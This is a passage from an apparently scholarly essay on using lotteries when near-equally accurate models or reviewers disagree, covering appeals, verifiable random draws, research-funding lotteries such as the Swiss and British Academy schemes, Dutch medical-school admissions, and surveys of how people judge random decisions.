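An applicant may want to know how to get a better answer next time, or may believe that the present answer is wrong. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue that standard explanations of a model's prediction give little help to an applicant who believes the answer is wrong. At most, these explanations show that the model is mistaken about somebody similar, which is true of most models. Freiesleben and colleagues propose three better grounds for appeal: incorrect data, relevant evidence that the model did not use, and disagreement between equally well-supported models.

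Recording the random number lets the university correct a decision based on wrong data without holding a new draw. Suppose the university listed Cara's activities as poor by mistake, and her number selected the activities model. The university can rerun the decision with the right data and the same number, and admit her. If her number had selected the grades model, she would still be rejected. Without the record, the university would have to hold a second draw, which could give an applicant another chance because of a trivial error in their file.

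The random number has no bearing on an appeal based on new evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student accused of cheating who can produce earlier drafts of the work. They prove that an ideal model makes no more mistakes on average when it takes extra evidence into account. If Ben can show that he is very likely to do well, the university has a reason to admit him whatever number he drew.

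Disagreement between models is a bigger problem for a lottery. Suppose 60 of 100 models would admit Ben and 40 would refuse him. Whichever answer his features justify, at least 40 of the models are wrong, so a university that picks one at random has at least a 40 per cent probability of picking a wrong one. This bound applies to the choice of model and doesn't mean that a decision to refuse Ben has a 40 per cent probability of being mistaken, because a model that refuses him makes no error if refusal is right.

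Freiesleben and colleagues want institutions to tell people how far the models disagree about them. They also want the models sampled without regard to the person's own features. The person-by-person search looks for a model that would change a particular person's prediction, so its models would not give a valid figure for that disagreement.

If such disagreement were enough to overturn a refusal, everyone who lost the draw could appeal successfully. The university would then admit every ambiguous applicant who complained, which favours people who know how to complain. To keep the lottery, it would have to treat the draw as settling the disagreement and hear appeals only about the data, new evidence or the conduct of the draw.

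In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to contest certain decisions based solely on automated processing. Freiesleben and colleagues think this right arguably entitles people to learn about disagreement between models, test how the model responds to other inputs and submit further evidence, though they note that the regulation gives very little detail about what contesting involves. They accept that their proposals could be expensive and might expose trade secrets, but doubt that an institution unable to support appeals should automate the decision.

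### Applying again

A person who loses a draw has a reason to try again at once. Wu and colleagues point out that even a random rule that is right about someone 99 per cent of the time will probably make a mistake within a few hundred attempts. An applicant whose case is ambiguous, with a 40 per cent chance each time, needs far fewer attempts to succeed. Places would tend to go to people with the time and money to keep applying.

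The institution can stop this by keeping each applicant's number and reusing it. The number has to be tied to the person, because if it were tied to the file, Ben might get a new one by changing a minor detail, such as his reported income. But when numbers are tied to people, he and his double can get different results again. Using a single number for everybody solves both problems but produces the all-or-nothing results in the table. Sharing numbers between similar files is a partial solution.

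A stored number can't stop Ben from applying under a false name or to another institution. The institution must also decide how long to keep the number. If it never expires, one unlucky draw becomes a permanent refusal, which the lottery was supposed to avoid. A university could keep the numbers for one admissions year and draw new ones the next.

### Proving that nobody rigged the draw

Ben might suspect that the university arranged for someone else to win. If the university records the number drawn, an auditor can check that it leads to the stated result, but an official could still have drawn several numbers and recorded only the convenient one. If an applicant has a 40 per cent chance, ten secret draws would produce at least one winning number more than 99 per cent of the time.

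A commitment makes this much harder. Before applications open, the university chooses a long secret number, called a seed, and publishes a digital fingerprint of it. Nobody can work out the seed from the fingerprint, or find a different seed that matches it. After the deadline, the university combines the seed with a number that nobody controls, such as the result of a public lottery drawn that day, and uses a published formula to calculate each applicant's number. It then reveals the seed, so anyone can check it against the fingerprint and repeat the calculation.

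Without the public number, an official who knew the applicants' reference numbers in advance could try many seeds before publishing a fingerprint. The seed keeps applicants from predicting their numbers and changing their applications to get better numbers. The university could refuse to reveal the seed after seeing an unwelcome result, so there must also be a rule for what happens if it refuses.

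Even an honest draw can use unfair chances. An official who wanted to help Ana could give more weight to models that favour her, widen the margin to include another such model, or alter her file. The university should publish fingerprints of the models and their probabilities when it publishes the seed's fingerprint. People could then check that the university did not change the models or probabilities later, though they would still need another way to judge whether it chose them well.

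### Other ways to decide about Ana

Suppose the university has trained 100 near-equal models, and 40 of them would admit Ana. The table compares the ways the university could decide.

| Procedure | Result for Ana | Main cost | Ambiguous people left with no chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw one model, each equally likely | 40% chance of a place | Identical applicants may get different results | None |
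| Majority vote | Refusal | Training many models | Those whom fewer than half the models favour |
| Abstention | No automatic decision | Somebody else has to decide | Depends on what happens next |
| Human review | Depends on the reviewer | Staff time | Unknown in advance |
| More data | Depends on the evidence | Delay and the expense of collecting it | Depends on the evidence |
| Admit everyone in the region | A place | More places and more unsuitable students | None |

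A majority vote gives the same answer to everyone with the same file, and it is less sensitive than a single model to randomness in training. But training many models is expensive, especially when they are large, as Ganesh and colleagues note. For people near the middle, the answer can still depend on chance. If 51 per cent of all the models that training might produce would admit someone, a vote of 101 of them will go against that person about 42 per cent of the time. In the earlier example with three models, each of which would admit a different one of Ana, Ben and Cara, a vote refuses all three by two to one.

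Cooper, Lee and colleagues, in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023), object that voting reduces the variation between models without solving the problem of arbitrary predictions. They propose that the system abstain when its models disagree too much. Their measure, self-consistency, is the probability that two of the models, picked at random, agree about a person. If B₁ of B models would admit someone and B₀ would refuse, it equals

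1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1)).

For Ana this is about 0.52. If the university required 0.75, at least 86 of the 100 models would have to agree before it gave an automatic answer, so it would not use the models to decide Ana's case. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a dissertation that includes this work, describes decisions about some people as effectively arbitrary because the variation is so large.

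Cooper and colleagues also prove that abstaining raises self-consistency, but this follows from their not counting abstentions as disagreements. Abstaining doesn't settle what should happen to Ana. If she gets no place until somebody decides, an abstention has the same effect as a refusal until then. A defendant in jail may have to stay there while waiting for a decision.

They test a second version that first combines groups of models by majority vote and then checks whether the votes agree. Voting first removes much of the disagreement that was supposed to protect Ana, so it can turn an abstention into a refusal. If each group had 51 models, about 93 per cent of the groups would vote against her. Her self-consistency would rise to 0.87, and the university would turn her down automatically even though 40 per cent of individual models favour her.

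Collecting more data is attractive when the tie comes from model uncertainty. If the tie comes from noise, more records of past students won't help, but an interview with Ana might. Both take time, which a person waiting for a loan or for release may not have. If the university interviews only ambiguous applicants, those whom every model rejects have no chance to present new evidence.

Giving everyone in the region the favourable outcome treats Ana and Ben alike and needs no draw, but can be costly. The bank in the earlier example loses an average of 1.5 units on each loan to an ambiguous applicant, so lending to all 100 would cost it twice as much as a draw that approves half. A university with too few places can't use this rule.

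The rule also moves the hard boundary to the edge of the region. It would always approve an applicant who had a favourable result from only one model in 100, and always refuse a similar applicant who had none. The size of the region therefore matters even more than it does for a draw, because adding a single unusual model could turn a certain refusal into a certain approval.

### When admissions officers have the last word

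An institution could instead show Ana's file to an experienced member of staff. Human reviewers also disagree with each other, and sometimes with their own earlier decisions, so their decisions would vary in ways nobody planned. Jain and colleagues deny that such inconsistency can replace a lottery. Nothing ensures that it gives people chances in line with their claims, and the same groups may repeatedly get the bad outcomes because of prejudice.

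In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues tested whether reviewers carry arbitrary differences between models into their own decisions. They studied a selective American university that received 19,545 applications in its 2022 regular admissions round. They built two models of about equal accuracy from past admissions decisions, one using the previous year's applicants and the other using those from the previous two years. Each model scored every applicant from 1 to 10.

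For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see. The officers did not know which model had produced the score. They also had the applicant's essays and recommendation letters, and the university never admitted or rejected anyone on the score alone.

The two models gave different scores to 14,305 applicants, or 73 per cent. The university admitted about 4.4 per cent of these applicants when the officers saw the higher score and 4.0 per cent when they saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). Among applicants who received a 9 or 10 from at least one model, the average difference was still only about half a point.

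Nor did the effect grow steadily as the models diverged. When the two scores were three points apart, showing the higher one went with an admission rate about 2.4 percentage points higher, but when they were five points apart, the rate was about 4.3 percentage points lower. (The published table reverses some of the signs, so these figures come from the admission rates it lists.)

Lee and colleagues say that their data rule out an average effect larger than about one percentage point. This result is weaker than it sounds, because with a baseline of only 4 per cent, an increase of one point would raise an applicant's chance by a quarter. Still, the experiment makes it unlikely that the officers simply followed the scores.

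This university in effect drew one of two near-equal models at random for each applicant, much as Ali and colleagues suggest, and the draw had little or no detectable influence on who got in. Such a draw gives Ana a real chance only if the institution acts on the model's score. When officers give the score little weight among many other factors, her chance depends mostly on the officers.

The result does not establish that the officers judged well. They may have paid little attention to the scores, or they may have used them but discounted small differences, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two. It also didn't test whether two officers would have agreed about the same applicant. Lee and colleagues warn against treating the result as a general endorsement of human review, and the earlier research they cite is mixed. In one American county, child welfare workers who used their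 own judgement narrowed a gap between Black and white children from 20 to 9 per cent. In Kentucky, judges were more likely to override a recommended bail decision and impose harsher terms when the defendant was Black.

### Defendants and pedestrians

Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice from their case for lotteries because defendants' claims don't compete. They add that a court must respect the defendant's procedural rights and try to establish whether the accusations are true. They worry that somebody might use their methods in criminal justice anyway, and warn that this could wrong the people concerned.

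Ali and colleagues used their data on defendants and police stops only to compare error rates. They decided nobody's case, so they did no such wrong in running the tests. But they treat decisions about defendants and police stops as the kind that their method could improve, and they make no exception for courts in their general argument.

The exclusion is most convincing for verdicts, where deciding at random would mean giving up on finding out what happened. The COMPAS predictions concern future reoffending, which no investigation could settle at the time of the decision, so the argument about finding the truth is weaker there. The point about competition still holds, because the number of releases is not usually fixed. If a prison had to release exactly 50 of 100 equally suitable prisoners to relieve overcrowding, their claims would compete, and a lottery would be much easier to defend.

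With police stops, a draw would decide who bears a burden. An officer would search some pedestrians because the models gave conflicting predictions about them and the draw selected them. Random airport checks are easier to justify, because the officer doesn't claim to suspect the person and every passenger can face the same chance of being checked. A stop based on a prediction singles the person out, and a random number adds no grounds for suspecting them.

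Ruling out the draw does not make a fixed model acceptable, because the defendant's freedom would then depend on which near-equal model the court had adopted. The court could treat disagreement between the models as a failure to show that the defendant is dangerous, and release everyone on whom they disagree, or it could hold full hearings in those cases without using the models. The person-by-person search marked half of the COMPAS defendants as ambiguous, so releasing them all would free many people who go on to reoffend, while holding full hearings would leave the models only half of the cases to decide.

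## Lotteries near the cut-off in research funding, medicine and education

Research funders face much the same problem as a university with several near-equal models. They receive more good proposals than they can afford to fund, and the experts who score them disagree about which are best. Several funders now draw lots among the proposals they can't reliably rank, and some have published the results.

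### Fund, draw or reject

In the usual design, the funder accepts the top tier of proposals, rejects the bottom tier and allocates the remaining money by lottery among those in the middle. A funder with money for 30 of 100 proposals might fund 25 outright, reject 65 and draw five winners from the other ten, giving each of those ten a 50% chance.

The main reason for the draw is that reviewers disagree. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, cite a Finnish comparison in which two panels scored the same proposals. The panels' agreement was 0.23, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A proposal near the cut-off may therefore win or lose depending on which panel reads it, much as Ben's result may depend on a random seed. Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, argued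 that reviewers should identify the best proposals and funders should then openly draw lots among them.

Goldberg and colleagues report that several funders also adopted lotteries partly to save time, by sparing panels long arguments over small differences. The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany says that panels seeking consensus tend to favour established topics, and that a draw encourages riskier proposals. It requires a quality check first, because a draw doesn't distinguish good proposals from weak ones.

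New Zealand's Health Research Council began using a lottery in 2013, according to *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, and the Swiss National Science Foundation followed in 2019. The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, started a trial in 2022 and has extended it to 2028 (*Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases*, 2025). Its experts sort applications into only two tiers, according to whether they meet a quality threshold. About 60 per cent do, and all of those enter the draw, so the strongest applicant has no better chance than one who barely passed.

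Feliciani, Luo and Shankar (2024), in *Funding lotteries for research grant allocation*, know of no funder that has given people in the same draw unequal chances. Research funding therefore provides no test of the weighted lotteries that Broome favours.

### How the Swiss funder decides who enters the draw

Members of a Swiss panel grade each proposal from 1 to 6. Heyard and colleagues treat assessor j's grade for proposal i as a sum:

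yᵢⱼ = ȳ + θᵢ + λᵢⱼ + error

Here ȳ is the average grade of all proposals, θᵢ is how far proposal i's true quality lies above or below the average, and λᵢⱼ allows for how strict or generous the assessor usually is. A low grade from an assessor who grades everyone harshly therefore counts less against a proposal.

The model gives a range of plausible values for each proposal's quality, with probabilities. From these the funder calculates the expected rank:

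ERᵢ = 1 + Σ P(θᵢ ≤ θₖ), summed over every other proposal k

If the first of three proposals has a 20 per cent probability of being worse than the second and a 10 per cent probability of being worse than the third, its expected rank is 1.3. The funder orders the proposals by expected rank and draws a provisional line at the last one it can afford. For each proposal, it also calculates a range that has a 50 per cent probability of containing the true rank. Proposals whose range crosses the line enter the lottery, unless there is enough money for all of them.

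Heyard and colleagues applied this to fellowship applications from February 2020. Three of the five panels would not have needed a draw. The medicine panel would have funded five proposals, rejected five and drawn two winners from the remaining four. The panel for science, technology, engineering and mathematics would also have drawn two winners from four proposals. Altogether, eight of the 79 proposals the panels discussed would have entered a draw.

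They call the 50 per cent range a political choice, made to keep the draws small because lotteries are controversial. A wider range would put more proposals in the draw. The funder's choice of range thus plays the same role as the margin ε in a search for near-equal models, and is just as open to dispute. The commentator Coe, in *Metascience comes of age*, asks why a difference of one mark or ten should matter if a difference of 0.2 of a mark doesn't. In the Swiss method the range depends on how much the grades vary, which answers Coe's question, but the 50 per cent figure has no such basis.

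In simulations with 50 proposals and ten assessors, the method estimated the true ranks with a mean squared error of 3.7, compared with 4.3 for simple averages. This supports the ranking method but not the draw, because the funder could use the better ranking to choose every winner. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* proves that, for a funder with a complete probability model, some fixed selection is always at least as good on average as any draw. The Swiss draw therefore needs another justification, such as fairness between close competitors or shorter meetings.

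The SNSF has since made the ranking and the draw part of a standard procedure that it can use in all its funding schemes. Its guidance for panel members prescribes a draw when the funding line falls within a group of proposals of similar quality.

### Who applies and who wins

The British Academy compared its small grants before and after it introduced the draw.

| Researchers | Share before the draw | Share with the draw |
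|---|---|---|
| Asian or Asian British: applications | 13% | 19% |
| Asian or Asian British: awards | 11% | 17% |
| Black or Black British: applications | 3% | 4% |
| Black or Black British: awards | 2% | 3% |

Each group's share of awards rose by as much as its share of applications, so the main change seems to have been in who applied. The small gaps between the two shares remained. A draw with equal chances can produce a gap only by luck, so any lasting gap must arise when experts apply the quality threshold. The comparison also has no control group, and other things may have changed after 2022.

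At the Volkswagen Foundation, the draw may have affected selection more directly. Women submitted one in six of the approved proposals before 2017. Under the new procedure they submitted one in four, the same as their share of applicants. But women's participation also rose in the later rounds, so the draw may not account for the whole increase.

A draw confined to close cases can't change the winners much. In simulations by Feliciani and colleagues, lotteries that only broke ties gave nearly the same results as ordinary peer review. The UK Metascience Unit's *A year in metascience (2025)* reports on simulations and trials of draws near the cut-off, and concludes that there is too little evidence to call them highly effective. The unit works partly within UKRI, Britain's largest public research funder, which has announced eight changes to how it will assess grants from October 2026. These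 include having applicants review each other's proposals more often and testing early rejection by staff, but not lotteries.

The unit's own trial, in which applicants reviewed proposals, suggests another response to disagreement, which is to add reviewers. On a scale from 0 to 1, consistency was 0.4 with three reviewers per proposal and 0.7 with nine. Unlike a draw, more reviews reduce the uncertainty, as more data can for a model.

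### Workload and cost

A draw near the cut-off may shorten a panel's meeting, but by then every applicant has written a full proposal and reviewers have read it. A draw may also attract more applications. The British Academy used one to reduce the burden on its assessors, yet applications rose from about 600 to more than 1,100 a round. Assessors no longer had to rank the applications that met the quality threshold, but they had almost twice as many applications to check against it.

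Drawing lots before the review saves much more work. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, studied a German programme for innovation in higher education. In 2024, applicants sent a description of up to 1,500 characters. The foundation drew 500 of the 5,792 eligible entries at random and invited those applicants to write a full proposal. It received 461 proposals and funded 152 after peer review.

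Applicants and their collaborators estimated that the short description took about 11 hours in total and the full proposal about 72. Luebber and colleagues put the cost of the whole process at €4.19 million, compared with €13.13 million for a conventional competition. The second figure is an estimate based on how confident applicants were that they would have written a full proposal without the draw.

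Women made up 38 per cent of award holders in 2022, and about 47 per cent in the two years with a lottery. However, the foundation had previously accepted applications on a first-come, first-served basis, so the comparison doesn't show how the lottery would differ from ordinary peer review. The saving also had a drawback for applicants, because more than nine in ten of them lost before any expert had judged their idea. The draw therefore did not choose between proposals that reviewers had found hard to separate.

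### One review can move an applicant between tiers

The draw in the three-tier design is supposed to make small differences in scores matter less, but a small difference can still decide who enters it. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* identified this flaw in 2025, and Goldberg and colleagues tried to remedy it in 2026. Suppose four applicants compete for two grants, with average scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The funder funds anyone above 0.8 and draws the remaining winner from the others above 0.42. The applicant with 0.4 narrowly misses the draw, which leaves the applicant with 0.7 alone in the middle tier and certain of a grant.

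Each applicant has five reviews. Suppose one reviewer raises the grade for the applicant at 0.4 by one point on a six-point scale. This is 0.2 on the scale from 0 to 1, so the applicant's average rises to 0.44. That applicant previously had no chance and now has an even chance in a draw for one grant. The other person in the draw had been guaranteed the grant, and lost that guarantee because a reviewer changed a grade on somebody else's proposal.

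Goldberg and colleagues tested how large such jumps could be with real reviews by changing one grade at a time by one point and recording the greatest effect on anyone's chance. When a tenth of the Swiss proposals received grants, a one-point change could shift someone's chance under the Swiss rule by 92 percentage points. With reviews from two machine-learning conferences, the largest shifts were 53 points for ICLR and 63 for NeurIPS. The researchers built the ranges by leaving out one reviewer at a time, so these worst-case figures describe the Swiss rule with different ranges from the ones the SNSF uses.

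### The Clipped Linear Lottery

Goldberg and colleagues' remedy, the Clipped Linear Lottery, is the straight-line rule described earlier, p = w · s + b, with chances kept between 0 and 1. With two grants and a slope w of 2, b is −0.6 before the reviewer changes the grade. The higher score would make the chances add up to more than two, so b falls to −0.64. The applicant whose score rose to 0.44 then has a 2 × 0.44 − 0.64 = 0.24, or 24 per cent, chance of a grant.

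| Score | Three tiers: before | Three tiers: after | Straight line: before | Straight line: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.4, then 0.44 | 0% | 50% | 20% | 24% |
| 0.7 | 100% | 50% | 80% | 76% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The funder can set a limit, L, on how much any change in the grades affects people's chances. If the grades change by a total of δ, the changes in everyone's chances can add up to at most L · δ. When the score is an average of r reviews, a slope of L · r/2 guarantees this. In the example, L is 0.8 and δ is 0.2, so the chances can change by at most 16 percentage points in total, and they change by 8.

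The straight-line draw's stability comes with a lower average total score. With the original grades, the draw produces 1.54 on average, while giving the grants to the top two would have produced 1.6. Goldberg and colleagues prove that no rule with the same limit can do much better in the worst case, unless the funder has money for a large share of the applicants.

The rule can also fund a weaker applicant over a stronger one, even when the funder is confident which is which. With a slope of 2, a gap of more than 0.5 between two scores guarantees that the stronger applicant never loses to the weaker one, but a smaller gap does not. Before the grade changed, the applicant with 0.4 would have beaten the one with 0.7 a fifth of the time. A funder could insist that a clearly better proposal never lose to a worse one, but this conflicts with stability. A funder that was sure of the whole ranking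 would then have to fund exactly the top two, and a tiny change in the scores of the second and third applicants could move a certain grant from one to the other.

### Planning for the least favourable ranking

MERIT, the 2025 method in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, prioritises that requirement. It uses only a range of possible quality for each proposal and is designed for the least favourable ranking.

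Suppose there is one grant, and proposals A, B and C have ranges of 5.0 to 5.8, 4.2 to 5.1 and 3.5 to 4.5. C can't be the best, because its whole range lies below A's, but either A or B might be. A funder that always chose A would miss the best proposal if B were better. An even draw between A and B gives the best proposal a one-half chance, whichever it is, and no other way of choosing has a better worst case. But the ranges of A and B barely overlap, so a funder willing to put probabilities on them would probably choose A.

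On simulated reviews from a model like the Swiss one, MERIT selected about as many of the truly best proposals as the Swiss rule did. Under the least favourable ranking that the ranges allowed, it selected up to 19 percentage points more of them. Some advantage was inevitable because MERIT maximises this worst-case measure. The result matters much more to a funder that wants protection against the worst case than to one that cares about the average.

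The table shows how MERIT would have divided the proposals or papers. There were places for about 30 per cent of the Swiss proposals. For NeurIPS, the places were long talks for papers that the conference had already accepted.

| Data and source of the ranges | Certain of a place | In the draw | Chances in the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss grants, statistical model | 28.3% | 3.4% | 50% |
| Swiss grants, allowing any value for missing grades | 5.4% | 26.9% | 75–94% |
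| NeurIPS, leaving out one reviewer at a time | 3.4% | 16.5% | 36–94% |
| NeurIPS, statistical model | 2.2% | 25.7% | 16–83% |

Which cases count as uncertain depends on the method used to identify them, and a better rule for setting chances does not change that. Of 353 Swiss proposals, 12 would enter the draw under one way of setting the ranges and 95 under the other. In the COMPAS data, either 12 or 50 per cent of defendants fell in the ambiguous region, depending on the search method.

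MERIT is usually less sensitive than the Swiss rule to a change in a single grade. In Goldberg and colleagues' tests with places for a tenth of candidates, changing one grade under MERIT moved a candidate's chance of selection by at most 47 percentage points on the Swiss data and about 31 or 32 points on the conference data. But with places for a third of the NeurIPS papers, changing one grade could move a paper's chance by 85 points under MERIT, compared with 59 under the Swiss rule.

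### Panels of reviewers and sets of models

Ali and colleagues would draw one model and follow its prediction. A funder could do the equivalent by picking one reviewer at random for each proposal and following that reviewer's recommendation. The funders described here instead combine the reviewers' grades and draw among proposals with similar results. A proposal that four in ten reviewers would fund would have a 40 per cent chance if the funder drew a reviewer, but might have no chance under the Swiss rule.

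Reviewers also differ in what they know, while near-equal models are usually trained on the same records. A panel can make a shared mistake, as a set of models can, but one reviewer may know something about the proposal that the others don't.

Funders have to refuse some good proposals because the money runs out, so we can learn little from their experience about lenders or courts that could give everyone in the ambiguous region the favourable outcome. Funders' figures on applicants, awards and working hours also cannot show that a draw treats people fairly. Fairness depends on what the institution owes people, and a lottery that attracted more applicants and cost less could still be unfair to someone with a much stronger claim.

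### Dutch medical schools

Lotteries make it easier to measure what the losers missed, because only chance separates them from winners with the same odds. In the 1970s, the Netherlands introduced a weighted lottery for places at its medical schools, as a compromise between rewarding high grades and giving all qualified applicants an equal chance. Every qualified applicant had some chance, and those with higher average grades in their final school examinations had better odds. If grades measure the strength of a claim, the lottery met both conditions that Jain and colleagues later set out.

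In the 1990s, an applicant with an average of 9.6 out of 10 lost the draw, which caused a public outcry. The Dutch government later guaranteed a place to anyone with an average of at least 8. The outcry was in effect Hooker's objection to weighted lotteries, and the guarantee resembled Jain and colleagues' partial lottery. The national lottery ended in 2017, but universities have been allowed to draw lots again since 2023.

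In 2016, the economist Nadine Ketel and colleagues used the lottery results to estimate what a medical degree was worth, allowing for the many losers who applied again and got in. They found that doctors earned at least 20 per cent more in every year after graduation than they would have earned in their next-best occupation, and almost 50 per cent more 22 years after the lottery. Losing therefore cost applicants a lot of money, and having had a chance did not make up for any of it. The study didn't test whether the weights were fair, or whether the people with higher grades became better doctors.

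### Antibodies during the COVID-19 pandemic

In the winter of 2021–22, the American hospital group UPMC had 450 doses of an antibody treatment that protected people with weak immune systems against COVID-19. More than 10,800 patients were eligible. The hospitals held a lottery that gave people from highly disadvantaged neighbourhoods twice the odds of other patients, because they wanted the doses to reach communities that often miss out on care. These patients had a chance of roughly 7 per cent, compared with 3.6 per cent for everyone else.

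Erin McCreary and colleagues reported in 2023 that people from these neighbourhoods made up 16.6 per cent of eligible patients but 29.1 per cent of those the lottery selected, close to the share of about 28.5 per cent expected from doubling their odds. Unlike in the grant lotteries, the draw itself changed the mix of winners, because the hospitals had decided in advance whom to favour.

Many of the patients selected in the lottery never received a dose, and Black patients who were selected were less likely to receive one than white patients who were selected. The hospitals could set each patient's chance of being offered a dose, but patients still had to hear about the offer, accept it and get to a clinic.

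## How people judge random decisions, and what weight their judgement carries

Ali and colleagues claimed that people would find a random decision more desirable than a fixed one, but they did not survey anyone. Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, later asked 358 adults in the United States how an organisation should decide when two equally good models disagree. Most preferred to have a human expert decide, and a random outcome was the least popular option.

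### What people choose when two models disagree

Meyer and colleagues first explained predictive multiplicity to participants using two models that each recognise four out of five pictures of cats and dogs but get a different picture wrong. Each participant then read about one of eight tasks, such as detecting tumours, selecting taxpayers for an audit or upgrading airline passengers, and learned that a second model agreed with human experts as often as the first. Participants then chose eight times between two ways to settle the cases on which the models disagreed. The researchers picked each pair at random and attached a small cost to some options, such as an extra $5 on an airline ticket.

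| What happens when the models disagree | How often people chose it when it was offered |
|---|---|
| A human expert decides | 79.5% |
| The organisation trains a more complex model | about 60% |
| The person gets the favourable outcome | about 58% |
| The organisation follows the original model | about 42% |
| The person gets the unfavourable outcome | about 33% |
| The outcome is random | 27.9% |

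The last two rows fit poorly with the idea that people value having some chance. Giving everyone in the ambiguous region the unfavourable outcome leaves nobody there any chance, yet people chose this option about as often as a random outcome (the difference was not statistically significant). This may be partly because an outcome one person dislikes can be good for others, for instance when a website removes a review that may be fake. The automatic unfavourable outcome was 18 percentage points more popular for tasks that impose a burden than for tasks that offer a benefit.

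Random outcomes, by contrast, were 11 points more popular for benefits than for burdens. They were also 8 points more popular when the stakes were low, but this difference was not significant after correcting for the number of tests. The researchers had expected people to accept randomness more readily where there is no objectively right answer, as in judging an employee's performance, but found a difference of only 1 point.

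Before they saw any of these options, the 358 people answered an open question about what the organisation should do. A human decision-maker was mentioned by 244 of them, and a random choice by ten. Five of those ten were thinking about seat upgrades.

None of the eight tasks involved a loan, a university place or release before trial. The survey described the draw only as choosing the outcome randomly and gave no argument for it. It therefore measured people's first reactions to a draw, which might change after they heard the case for one.

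People rated the system's fairness on four seven-point questions before and after learning about the second model, and the average rating barely changed (p = 0.70). In an exploratory analysis, ratings of whether the system would make good and fair decisions fell slightly, by 0.12 points, while ratings of whether it was appropriate to use it rose by 0.13. Nobody in the survey learned that their own result depended on which model the organisation used. Meyer and colleagues expect that learning this would have lowered the ratings.

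### Why people prefer one model to a draw

People chose to follow the original model about 14 percentage points more often than they chose a random outcome. This is puzzling, because someone who applies once and doesn't know what the model will decide has the same chance of a favourable outcome either way. Ana's chance before any draw was likewise the same whether the university drew one model and kept it or drew a new one each time. Meyer and colleagues suggest that people imagined dealing with the system repeatedly, or that they valued the accountability and predictability of a fixed model. They did not test either explanation.

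Self-interest alone would not explain the preference for random outcomes, even if people expect to face the decision repeatedly. Someone who applies for a benefit every year is more likely to get it at least once with a new random draw each time than with a model that never changes. But new draws also make a person more likely to bear a burden at least once, which may be one reason why random outcomes were less popular for burdens than for benefits.

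People may also have thought that a random outcome would be less accurate. Choosing at random between two equally accurate models is, on average, as accurate as using either one, but respondents would have had to work this out themselves, just after reading that the original model agreed with experts most of the time.

### Coin tosses in the emergency room

People reject random decisions even when no model is involved. *Decisions by coin toss* (Keren and Teigen, 2010) reports ten experiments, mostly with Dutch students. In the main scenario, a car accident has critically injured a 69-year-old woman and a 32-year-old man, and the hospital has only one intensive-care place. The man caused the accident but has longer to live. Some participants judged whether the arguments for saving one were stronger than those for saving the other. Others had to choose between saving the woman, saving the man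 and tossing a coin.

| Decision | Judged the two sides equal | Chose the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care: most appropriate choice | 59% | 17% |
| Intensive care: fairest choice | 76% | 36% |
| One kidney for two patients | 53% | 26% |
| First author of an article | 42% | 30% |
| Theatre or concert | 42% | 52% |

In the three medical cases, far fewer people chose the coin than judged the two sides equal. For the article and the evening out, the differences were not statistically significant.

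The paper's results on fairness are mixed, although its subtitle calls coin tosses "Inappropriate but fair". In one experiment, 39 per cent of participants ranked the coin as the fairest procedure, more than chose any other, but the alternatives were all procedures that the researchers presented as random, such as having a nurse draw a name blindly. Participants rated the fairness of tossing a coin for the intensive-care place at about 3 on average, on a scale from 0 to 10. They seem to have thought it unfair to decide who lives by lottery, even if a coin toss is a fair way to run one.

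Keren and Teigen also tested an exact tie, replacing the two patients with two middle-aged women and giving no reason to favour either. Philosophers who disagree about lotteries come closest to agreeing in a case like this. But the tie made little difference to participants who saw this case first, who rated the acceptability of tossing a coin at only 3.0 out of 10 on average. Those who had already rated the original case gave it 5.5. Comparing the cases may have helped them notice that there was no reason to choose one woman over the other.

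### Voting on how to share a bonus

The students in these experiments were deciding about imaginary patients. Bouacida and Foucart (2022), in *Rituals of Reason*, asked 1,324 online workers to vote on how to give a real bonus of $1.60 to half of their group. One option was always a lottery based on whether the digits in a state draw were odd or even. The alternative was one of three procedures that were just as unpredictable:

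- a rock-paper-scissors contest in which players fixed their moves in advance
- guessing which paintings one of the researchers preferred
- an arbitrary algorithm that nobody could follow

Sixty-one per cent voted against the lottery when the alternative was rock-paper-scissors or the paintings, but only 43 per cent did when it was the algorithm. Most people therefore preferred a procedure that seemed to reward skill over an open lottery, but preferred the lottery over a plainly arbitrary procedure. Bouacida and Foucart's 2025 version of *Rituals of Reason* reports two experiments and again finds that people are averse to lotteries, particularly when the alternative resembles a contest of merit.

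This might help explain why people in the survey by Meyer and colleagues preferred the original model to a draw. A decision based on an applicant's features appears well founded, even if an equally well-founded model would give the opposite answer. If people came to see the choice of model as no better founded than the arbitrary algorithm, they might prefer the lottery. However, they had already read that a second model was equally good, and this alone did not make them prefer the lottery.

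### Researchers who entered a lottery

People who have applied for funding under a lottery view it more favourably. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of applicants for the Explorer Grants of New Zealand's Health Research Council, which support risky ideas. A panel decides which ideas are viable and could transform their field, and the council then draws lots among them. Of the 126 people who replied, 63 per cent accepted the lottery for these grants and 25 per cent did not. Only 40 per cent accepted a lottery for other grants.

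| Applicants | Accept a lottery for Explorer Grants | Accept one for other grants |
|---|---|---|
| Asked before the results, 2019 | 37 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Won the draw | 18 of 23 | 13 of 23 |
| Lost the draw | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Rejected by the panel | 21 of 48 | 12 of 48 |

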